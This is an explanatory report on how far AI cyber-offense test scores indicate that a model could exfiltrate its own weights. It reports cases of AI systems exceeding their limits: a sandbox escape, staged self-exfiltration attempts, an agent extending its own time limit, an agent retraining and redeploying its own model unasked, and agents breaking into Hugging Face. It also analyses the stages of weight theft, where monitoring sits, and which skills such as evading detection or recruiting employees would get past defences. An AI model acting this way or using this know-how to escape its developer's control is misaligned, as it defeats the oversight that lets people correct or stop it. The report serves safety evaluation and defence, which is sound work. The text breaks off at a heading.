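# Cyber-offense evaluations as evidence that an AI model could steal its own weights

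## What it means for a model to steal its own weights

AI developers, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, test how well language models can hack. Some tests are puzzles with one hidden answer. Others have a model run a long attack on a simulated company network. Developers use the results when deciding how heavily to guard a model. The results also bear on a narrower question that few of the tests address directly, which is how strongly a model's ability to break into a simulated company network suggests that it could steal its own weights.

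A model is made up of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Running the model means computing with them, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it without its developer's consent. In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights to a computer that its developer does not control.

### Leike's argument

The first clear statement of the idea is *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, which Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in September 2023. Several groups were already building tests for dangerous skills such as weapons advice, persuasion and hacking. Leike proposed that for misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, the key question was whether the model could steal its own weights.

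Leike argues that a developer controls a model if the developer can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. If a developer notices that a model it controls is causing harm, it can stop the model, which limits further harm. Once a copy runs on someone else's server, the developer can only appeal to the server's owner, who may not respond. Recovering the model is also nearly hopeless, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. Leike's rule of thumb for the near future is therefore that you control a model if it is running on your servers.

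A burden of proof follows. If a model has the ability to leave, its developer has to show that the model is aligned enough not to make a serious attempt, and nobody has an easy way to show that. If the model lacks the ability, the developer can exclude the theft without settling what the model would do given the chance. (Models with published weights fall outside the argument, since their release has already put copies beyond anyone's control.)

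Leike names three broad routes: the model could persuade an employee to take the weights out, trick an employee into doing so, or exploit security flaws in the infrastructure that runs it. He sets aside several skills that sound relevant. For instance, the model would not need to be good at machine-learning research, because it would only have to install and debug existing software for running the weights. He thinks autonomous replication, meaning the ability to keep copies running and pay for their computing, matters only after the weights are out. He expects it to be easier than the theft, since far more people could do it than could get the weights out of the company.

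Leike grouped these skills differently from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published four months earlier. That paper listed exfiltration of a model's "code and weights" under self-proliferation, along with earning money and renting cloud computers, and listed cyber-offense separately. Leike ties the theft to hacking and persuasion and treats the other skills as ones the model would use afterward. A developer that uses his grouping will look to its cyber tests for an early warning, while one that uses the earlier grouping may look first to its tests of autonomy.

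Leike's post makes an argument and reports no experiment. Its remark that the best models were still bad at such tasks describes 2023, but its account of a proper test is still sound. The difficulty of the theft depends on the defences, so Leike wanted evaluators to measure whether a model could persuade real engineers at the company and find flaws in the software that protects "the lab's actual servers". By that standard, a test on an invented network is a proxy, and its value depends on how closely that network resembles the real one.

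### Four events that are easy to confuse

Reports of AI systems "escaping" cover at least four different kinds of event. Telling them apart requires two more terms. An agent is a model that works through a task by issuing commands. Its harness is the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory.

The mildest of the four is a sandbox escape. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to contain an agent's commands, and an escape means that a command reached beyond it. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces a passage from Anthropic's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) about a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model obtained broad internet access from a machine that should have reached only a handful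 of services, and the researcher learned of it from an unexpected email. However, Anthropic states in a footnote to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that the secured computer was separate from the system that held the weights, and that the model did not demonstrate an ability to access the weights or any of the company's internal systems. An escape can also lead to a break-in elsewhere, as when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) covers.

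A model has stolen its own weights only if the file of learned numbers has reached a machine outside the company. An agent can work on the internet for days without this happening, because it can send commands to other machines while its weights stay where they were.

In a third kind of event, the weights stay on the developer's own machines, but an agent starts more copies of the model there without permission and without the safety measures the developer would have attached. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* calls this a rogue internal deployment. Leike's rule of thumb doesn't fit this case well, because the copies are still running on the developer's servers and the developer could delete them, but only after discovering them.

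Finally, an agent can copy its harness without copying its weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 essay on the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, puts the text files that give one of these agents its character and instructions at about 50 kilobytes, and the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at roughly a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files would upload in well under a second and the weights in a little over nine days. The copied agent still needs a model to run on, so it must pay for access or steal it. The company that supplies the model can cut it off, although the agent may then switch to another supplier or to a model with open weights. The essay describes this kind of copying as much less dangerous than weight theft but likely to happen sooner.

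As of October 2026, the evidence is stronger for some of these types than for others. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking in and breaking out among those that have already happened, and classes full escape and infiltrating a company from inside as hypothetical.

### Where the weights sit

Escaping a sandbox is different from stealing weights because of how companies arrange their computers. "The machine the agent runs on" usually refers to at least three machines. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, describes the standard design.

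The inference server holds the weights and computes the model's replies. The harness server (which Redwood calls the scaffold server) manages the agent's loop, and the execution server runs the agent's commands. When a user submits a task, the harness server gathers the instructions and background and sends them to the inference server, which returns text that may contain a command. If it does, the harness server passes the command to the execution server, adds the result to the agent's record and calls the inference server again. The loop continues until the agent finishes or gets stuck. A natural point for a safety check is just before the harness server sends a command to the execution server. It can use a second, more trusted model to check whether the command looks safe, and can hold the command back for a person to review.

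When an agent runs a command that lists every file on "its" computer, the list comes from the execution server, which normally does not hold the weights. Companies keep the weights elsewhere partly for security, but also because inference needs specialised chips and it is cheaper to share one pool of them among many users. A central harness service can likewise direct many execution machines. Redwood Research expects even a fairly careless company to end up with this layout.

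Developers themselves have confirmed only part of this. Anthropic's footnote on Mythos Preview says that, in that test, the sandbox and the weights were on separate systems, and that systems holding weights are subject to "significant additional security measures". OpenAI's system card for its o1 model describes an agent that sends commands to a separate execution environment. Redwood infers that this "agent" was further divided into a harness server and an inference server; its post says the distinction "almost surely existed". The post also says that its description of ChatGPT's code-running feature is an assumption. Neither developer's statement establishes that the separation holds everywhere inside the company, in particular for agents that do research on the company's own models.

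That last case matters because the layout has exceptions. Redwood Research thinks some research will probably require weights on the execution server, where the agent can handle them directly. The AI company can monitor every request that goes through a shared inference service, but it has much less control over what an agent does with weights it already has. Small projects often separate these systems even less. The Japanese company Sakana AI let its automated "AI scientist" execute code on the same machine that ran its harness, and the agent edited its own code to give itself a longer time limit.

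The security company Irregular describes a more striking exception in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026). A coding agent received a routine software-maintenance task in an environment where it could access the open weights of the model that powered it. In controlled experiments, the agent retrained that model and deployed the new version for the application and for future instances of itself, though nobody had told it to train or replace anything. The agent stole nothing, and the weights were already public, but the experiment shows that an agent's access to its own weights depends on the installation, and that a developer can make that access easier without meaning to.

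### The model as thief and the outsider as thief

Criminals and foreign governments may also want a model's weights, and companies grade their defences by the kind of attacker each security level should stop. Leike insists that self-exfiltration is a different threat. The two threats differ mostly in where the attacker starts. Redwood Research gives the example of a Claude agent working on a customer's laptop. The model runs in Anthropic's data centre, but its commands run on the laptop, which has no special access to the data centre. An agent trying to hack its way to its weights from there would have no advantage over any other outside hacker.

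An agent that does research inside the company may start with legitimate accounts, internal documents and permission to propose changes to the company's code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, therefore recommends that a developer treat its AI system as an untrusted insider and limit and monitor its access. Most hacking tests start the agent as an outsider or as an intruder with a small foothold, so their scores apply better to the laptop case than to the research cluster.

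The two kinds of theft can also overlap. A person inside or outside the company might instruct a model to exfiltrate itself. Shah and colleagues mention the reverse, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious human to help.

### What a test score can support

The most common hacking test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a puzzle in which the player must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Each challenge tests a few skills and has a clear pass or fail result. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network. The agent must carry out a multi-step attack, using what it finds on one machine to reach the next.

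Scores on both depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Testers can supply better tools and prompts, allow more attempts, or use a version of the model from which the developer has removed the trained refusals. A poor score may reflect weak elicitation more than the model's lack of ability.

This affects the two directions of inference unequally. Developers have relied on rule-out evidence, which shows that a capability is absent. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. The developer picks a level of capability at which harm becomes possible, matches it to a score on a set of tests, and argues that a model below that score needs no special safeguards. They caution, in discussing human misuse, that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the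 testers did. For weight theft, there is a second gap. A model that fails every hacking test under strong elicitation probably cannot take the route through software flaws, but its failure is not evidence about the two routes through employees.

Rule-in evidence shows that a capability is present, and it has to meet a higher standard than rule-out evidence. A solved CTF challenge is good rule-in evidence for the skill it tests. For weight theft, a model would have to complete the whole chain of steps, against defences like a real developer's, and end up with a usable copy outside the developer's systems. As models improve and pass the easier tests, developers can no longer cite failures on those tests to rule out weight theft, but the passes don't prove that the models could do it.

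### Ability and willingness

All of this concerns what a model can do, not whether it would attempt the theft. Shevlane and colleagues based their testing scheme on this distinction, using "dangerous capability evaluations" to test ability and "alignment evaluations" to test a model's propensity to use that ability harmfully. Willingness here means how often a model makes the attempt under given conditions, and implies nothing about inner wishes.

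Hacking tests mostly measure ability, since the testers ask for the attack. The Mythos Preview escape is also evidence of ability, because the simulated user requested it. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* (2026), a cyber security expert said that the testers had relaxed some normal controls to measure capability and had underestimated the models, and that "capability is not the same thing as intent". This is a sound reply to claims that AI models want to be free. It is less reassuring to people who guard the weights, because a model could still steal them if a badly specified goal rewarded the theft.

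There is little direct evidence on whether models are willing to steal their own weights, and it depends heavily on how the test is staged. Simon Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* reproduces an extract from OpenAI's system card for o1 that reports one staged test from 2024. When the model came across planted memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement, it tried to exfiltrate what it took to be its weights in 2% of cases. The test did not measure ability, because no real defences stood in the way. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, observes that such behaviour typically follows specific triggers of this sort. It cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and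 2025.

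## What the theft would require and where cyber tests measure it

An agent trying to steal its own weights would have to solve several problems, and a typical hacking test poses only one or two of them. The agent would first have to learn the layout of the company's systems, since its commands normally run on a machine that does not hold the weights. It would then need to gain access beyond its sandbox and reach the machines that store the weights. Sella Nevo, a research director at the American policy institute RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that encryption or a protected device may still prevent an intruder who reaches those machines from getting the weights.

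Next, the agent would have to move a very large file out of the company. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limiting how fast data can leave the company's network to exploit this. Anthropic hopes these limits will eventually make it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even for an attacker who has otherwise broken deep into its systems. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

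The agent would also have to avoid detection throughout, because a company that noticed in time could cut off its access.

Finally, after the theft is complete, the stolen copy would need somewhere to run before it could do anything. Nevo calls the computing cost negligible for a thief. Generating text costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million. But he is thinking of criminals and governments, who already have money and computers, and an AI agent would have to obtain both.

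### Which tests cover which stages

CTF challenges and cyber ranges are two of the four kinds of test relevant to these stages. The third is the vulnerability benchmark, which gives a model real software with known flaws and scores whether it can find the flaws or show that an attacker could exploit them. The fourth is the replication test, in which an agent tries to set up a working copy of itself.

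Replication tests vary widely in difficulty. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades agents on a scale that starts at level 0, where the agent copies a file within its own working folder. At level 2 the agent copies itself into a neighbouring container or virtual machine, and at level 4 it spreads across a network. Only the upper levels closely resemble any part of a weight theft, so a claim that a model "can replicate" should include the level.

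In the table below, "measured" means the agent must carry out the whole stage in the test, though not necessarily against a real company's defences. "Partly measured" means the test covers only part of the skill, or only some versions of the test cover it.

| Stage | CTF challenge | Vulnerability benchmark | Cyber range | Replication test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the layout of the systems | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Measured | Partly measured |
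| Gaining access beyond the sandbox | Partly measured | Partly measured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Reaching the machines that hold weights | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured | Unmeasured |
| Moving a very large file out | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured |
| Avoiding detection throughout | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Having somewhere to run the copy | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured |

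CTF challenges and vulnerability benchmarks fill only one row because they usually give the model its target, so it does not have to work out which of a company's machines matters or how to reach it. Finding and exploiting flaws is useful for leaving a sandbox, but these tests rarely use flaws in sandbox software.

A cyber range covers more of the theft because it tests whether an agent can move through an unfamiliar network, the general skill it would need to reach the weights. But ranges don't reproduce the protections that a company puts around its weights, and they measure detection only where their designers include defenders or alarms.

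Replication tests mostly cover the later steps of the theft. They usually put the weights where the agent can copy them, so they don't test whether it could reach them. The agent has to transfer real model files and get the copy running, but the testers supply the receiving machine, and the files may be far smaller than a leading model's weights. *SOCK* includes stealth in its scoring formula, but hiding a process on a test machine is much easier than hiding terabytes of outgoing traffic from a security team.

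### RAND's attackers and defences

RAND's study is about human thieves, but it gives an idea of how much of the problem these tests leave out. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts vouched for unpublished cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

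The vectors fall into nine categories. RAND groups four of these under digital cybersecurity: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing the main defences. These four contain 15 of the 38 vectors. The other 23 cover attacks specific to AI, unusual forms of access to data or networks, physical entry, suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Hacking tests cover some of the 15 digital vectors and rarely any of the others.

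That does not give an agent 23 further options, because seven of the vectors involve physical access, including an armed break-in and a military takeover, which it could use only by enlisting people. The count matters more to the defender. RAND warns that separate categories often provide independent paths to the weights, so strong protection against one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a thief could take a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights even if the rest of the system is well protected.

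RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class each level should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Restricted access to sensitive material; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept on servers only; monitoring of copies |
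| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights; software that lets staff use them with less risk of copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for an agent inside the company, because SL2 does not cover insider threats. At SL3, the company gives fewer people access to the weights and has them work through software that makes copying hard. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for Google DeepMind, with interfaces that support ordinary research and that the company can harden. An agent restricted to such an interface could use the weights without being free to copy the file.

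In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed more as the levels rose. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Any claim to have reached one of the higher levels therefore depends partly on a disputed view of what that level requires.

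RAND also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. It counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if many steps remained. For most vectors, the experts assumed the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The scores therefore measure parts of a theft, much as hacking tests do, and do not give the probability that anyone would get the weights out of a well-defended company.

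### What companies claim about their security

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, whose numbers are easy to confuse with RAND's. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic must be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal its weights to meet the security standard for ASL-3, the third level on that scale. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on the measures it was using to implement the standard, which included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' devices, and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Anthropic wrote that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

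Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* notes that the framework recommends protection rising from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4 as models become more capable, with SL4 for models that can do AI research almost without people. The article objects that these are only recommendations and that the framework gives no details that would make the plans credible.

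According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading companies were broadly at SL3 by 2026, which would mean that they could stop criminal groups and insiders but not a determined state. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised people used Claude Mythos Preview through access given to an outside contractor. Using a model is different from possessing its weights, but the incident shows how a supplier can let in people whom the company's own controls were supposed to keep out. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy extends its security requirement to insider threats and that SL4 appears in its recommendations for the whole industry.

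Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), connects weight security with the models' own hacking ability. It says offensive cyber was the main reason for changes in the company's latest risk report, including in the appendix on weight security, even though cyber is not one of the four threats that Anthropic's policy formally covers.

These are companies' own statements and outside readers' judgements of them, which are weaker evidence than an inspection of the systems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a shared element of twelve developers' policies, so the aim is widespread, but it is harder to establish how well companies carry it out. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a field that relied on voluntary commitments and inconsistent approaches, with no authority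 to verify or enforce them. An "SL3" label is best read as a rough estimate of the defences an agent would face.

### How an agent differs from a human attacker

Each of RAND's five classes includes all the abilities of the classes below it. An AI agent might not fit any of them. For example, it might find unknown software flaws at a rate that only a state could match, yet be unable to walk into an office and plug in a device, which many amateurs could do. Calling an agent "equivalent" to one class would therefore overstate some of its abilities and understate others.

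The starting point also differs. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the American government should treat the AI models it uses as potential insiders. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with an action that does damage, intentionally or not. Access can include special knowledge of the organisation as well as passwords and permissions. A research agent inside an AI company may have both kinds of access, in which case it has completed the first two stages of the theft before doing anything wrong.

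A company has more control over an AI agent than over a human insider, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far, for weight theft, when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders. The company can log an agent's commands, hold them back at the harness, or stop the agent entirely. Until a copy runs elsewhere, the agent needs the company's servers to compute each next step, so switching off the model ends the intrusion unless a program the agent started earlier continues it. A dismissed employee keeps their memory and can try again from home. The memo's own recommendations, which include continuous monitoring and prompt withdrawal of access, rely on this kind of control.

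The advantage disappears if nobody checks the logs in time, or if an agent manages to run outside the monitored harness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats human insiders, weight theft and misbehaviour by AI systems as separate sources of risk. An agent stealing its own weights fits at least two of these categories, so a company that assigns them to different teams also needs someone to consider them together.

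### From stage scores to a joint rate

Even good measurements of separate stages do not add up to a measurement of the theft. Suppose that a theft needs four stages, and that a model succeeds at them 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. If success at one stage has no bearing on success at another, the chance of getting through all four is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1296, or about 13%.

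The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Without it, the same four rates only limit the chance of passing every stage to somewhere between 0 and 30%. In 100 attempts, the model fails at the hardest stage 70 times, so at most 30 attempts can succeed, and all 30 do if they also go well at the other stages. At the other extreme, the model fails 10 times at one stage, 20 at another, 40 at a third and 70 at the hardest. These 140 failures are enough to put at least one in every attempt, in which case none succeeds.

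In real attempts, success at one stage could make success at another more or less likely. A carelessly run company is likely to be weak at several stages, which pushes the joint rate up towards 30%. But behavior that helps at one stage can hurt at another. An agent that explores a network quickly may learn more about it but also set off more alarms. If one test rewards speed and another rewards stealth, a model can score well on both by behaving differently in each, though it could not behave both ways in one intrusion.

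Testers can avoid the independence assumption by making the agent run the stages in sequence and calculating each stage's success rate from only the attempts that reached it. Multiplying these conditional rates gives the chance of completing the whole chain. Separate tests cannot supply them because each test starts from a position that the testers have prepared. In the chained runs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents that did not refuse found their target 96–100% of the time, but completed the replication in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third.

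The upper limit of 30% holds however the stages depend on each other, but only if every route to the theft includes the hardest stage. If that stage is reaching the machines that hold the weights, a model could skip it by recruiting an employee who can already read the weights. Without that stage, the upper limit rises to 60%, and the product of the remaining three rises to 43%. The employee may also make some of those stages easier.

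Such routes can be more open than they look. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris to imagine that 50 employees have full access to the weights, and that the head of the company is 98% sure, for each employee, that they would never leak them. If the employees' choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third. His example is about human leaks in general and does not estimate how well a model could persuade anyone, but it shows why a low score on one technical stage cannot rule out a high risk from all routes together.

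Weak elicitation can also make the limit too low. Suppose the 30% came from a test with poor tools, and a better harness would have raised it to 70%. The hardest stage would then be the one at 60%, and the product would rise from 13% to about 30%. A small sample also leaves the true rate uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to about 65%.

RAND's feasibility scores each apply to a single operation, and RAND cautions that at least one success is more likely across many operations. With a 13% chance of success each, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. An agent inside a company probably wouldn't get ten independent attempts, because a detected failure might lead the company to stop the agent or repair the weakness. How much repeated attempts raise the risk therefore depends on how likely the company is to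 detect them, which hacking tests measure poorly.

### Ruling the theft out and ruling it in

Showing that a model cannot steal its own weights takes less evidence than showing that it can, because the model must be able to complete every necessary stage of the theft. A model that passes every test of finding flaws and crossing networks may still have no way to get a terabyte of weights past the company's limits on outgoing data.

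Failure at a stage rules out the theft only if the agent in question would have to pass that stage. An agent confined to a sandbox has to get out of it, but a research agent whose job already gives it wider access does not. An agent also doesn't need to reach other machines to get the weights if its experiments put them on the machine where its commands run. A developer that relied on failures at these stages would rule out theft by some of its agents, but not by the ones best placed to carry it out.

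Moving the file out is a better candidate, because an agent that steals its weights over the network has to do it wherever it starts. But the result at this stage depends heavily on the company's defences, which is why Leike wanted tests against the real ones. RAND's SL4 measures include such a test, in which a company makes automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate its own weights. If the attacker were a well-equipped agent with the access that research agents really have, repeated failure would be good evidence that this model could not take the weights over the network past those defences. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the agent's permissions or the network.

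## Evidence from tests of single hacking skills

Tests of single hacking skills are the most direct measure of whether a model can break through a software barrier such as a sandbox. Scores have risen quickly, and in September 2026 OpenAI retired two of its main tests because its models were solving nearly everything in them. The scores are good evidence that leading models can find and exploit software flaws, but their value as evidence that a model could steal its own weights depends on what the tests leave out.

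### How a capture-the-flag test runs

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a professional CTF set drawn from publicly available challenges in web applications, cryptography, analysing a program to find its weakness, attacking a program while it runs, and a miscellaneous category. An in-house expert judged which challenges require professional skill. Solving one must take at least two chained exploitation steps and more than copying a textbook example.

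The model receives a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed and a harness that lets it run commands much as a person would. OpenAI runs 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in 12 attempts.

Rare successes raise the score a lot under this rule. If a model solves a challenge in only one of its 16 attempts, a random choice of 12 attempts would include that success 75% of the time, so the usual way of calculating pass@12 gives the model 75% of the credit. With two successes, it gets 95%. OpenAI writes that it records the figure "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt), which may mean that it picks the most favourable 12 and gives full credit for a single success. Generous scoring makes sense for a developer that wants to know whether a skill exists at all, but the resulting score is a poor guide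 to how reliably the model succeeds.

### The rise in scores

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Most of the older challenges had become too easy by the time of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI assembled a harder set of 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of compute. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that series, scored 96.7% on the harder set, according to OpenAI's system card for the series. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the challenges are different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the CTF set among the tests that the company has retired as saturated, meaning that scores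 are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

The UK AI Security Institute has its own suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert tasks of 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The institute judged GPT-5.5's lead to be within the margin of error. It also found that performance kept improving up to its limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so these scores may be too low.

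Scores on OpenAI's CTF set have risen so high that the set is now of little use for ruling out hacking ability in the company's strongest models. In August 2025, OpenAI could still point to many professional challenges that its newest model failed, but a model that scores 96.7% fails almost none.

### Flaws in real software

CVE-Bench uses flaws found in real web applications, whereas the designer of a CTF challenge usually plants the flaw. The benchmark is named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of such flaws. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble setting up the other six. The model received a general description of its task but no source code, so it had to find the flaw by probing the application from outside.

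OpenAI reports pass@1 over three attempts, the average success rate of a single attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, so the high level of both scores is more informative. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward, and the company wanted to know whether a model could exploit them consistently. A consistent attacker makes fewer failed attempts for a detection system to notice.

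Many flaws at first only let an attacker crash a program. The attacker then has to develop the crash into an exploit, which makes the program do something of the attacker's choosing. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser), and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must run code that it has no permission to run and retrieve a flag that it could not otherwise reach. Another AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

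With standard protections turned off and two hours for each task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (about 13%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Wang and colleagues then turned the protections on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again, or about 5% of the full set. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 solved 3 of its 54, and the weaker models solved none.

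For weight theft, even the higher numbers may be too low, for three reasons:

- **Time.** In a separate run with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.
- **Giving up.** Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 that the older Opus 4.6 solved. It often stopped early after judging that the flaw was not exploitable. Some of those judgements may have been right, since nobody has shown that every flaw in the set is exploitable.
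- **Other flaws.** Mythos Preview retrieved the flag in 226 tasks, but 69 of those did not count because it had used a different flaw from the intended one. The rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but a thief could use any flaw that worked.

Later scores are higher. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But scores from different runs are hard to compare. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95%, about twice its score in the original paper, so differences in testing conditions can matter as much as a new model. For Astra, OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks, limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could run, and kept the test environment offline. Keeping it offline makes it harder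 for a model to escape from the test, which became a concern after agents hacked Hugging Face during an ExploitGym run in July 2026.

### The skills that most tests neglect

Google DeepMind tried to find out how much of a real attack such tests cover. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. It draws on these and other records of attacks to identify seven typical patterns: phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a system so that nobody can use it), intercepting communications, attacks that use unknown flaws, and two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

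They divided each attack into the seven stages of an established model of intrusions, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. They used breach records and expert estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. To test those stages, they chose 50 challenges from a private collection held by the security company Pattern Labs, so that an AI model could not have seen the solutions in training.

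Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and often overlook evading detection, hiding malicious code and keeping access after the first break-in (persistence). They also considered reconnaissance under-researched. An agent stealing its own weights would need most of these skills. But they based their seven attack patterns on what human attackers have done, so none describes an insider copying out terabytes of data.

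The scores on these challenges are now only of historical interest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hard ones. It did best on operational security, which means avoiding detection and hiding who is behind an attack, with a success rate of 40%, compared with about 6% on exploiting flaws. According to the paper, this may be because the operational security challenges needed fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands, which the model often got wrong.

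More recent models have the opposite profile. Irregular has tested several OpenAI models on challenges that isolate single skills, and OpenAI's system cards give these average success rates:

| Model | Simulated network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

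Scores for exploiting flaws have reached the maximum, while scores for evasion have stayed near half of that. The comparison is rough because the suite is small (22 challenges in the Astra test) and Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on only a subset. Still, Astra failed two of the 22 challenges completely, and both must have been evasion challenges, since it succeeded every time in the other two categories.

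### What carries over to weight theft

OpenAI writes that CTFs "only test pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills" and do not show whether a model can design and run a realistic attack from start to finish. It calls CVE-Bench "only a limited measure of aggregate cyber risk" because the benchmark covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in operating systems more important. It therefore treats high scores on CTFs, CVE-Bench and its simulated-network test as "necessary but not sufficient" for its High rating in cybersecurity.

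OpenAI wrote those warnings about cyberattacks in general. A theft of weights differs from the tests in further ways.

#### Known solvable targets

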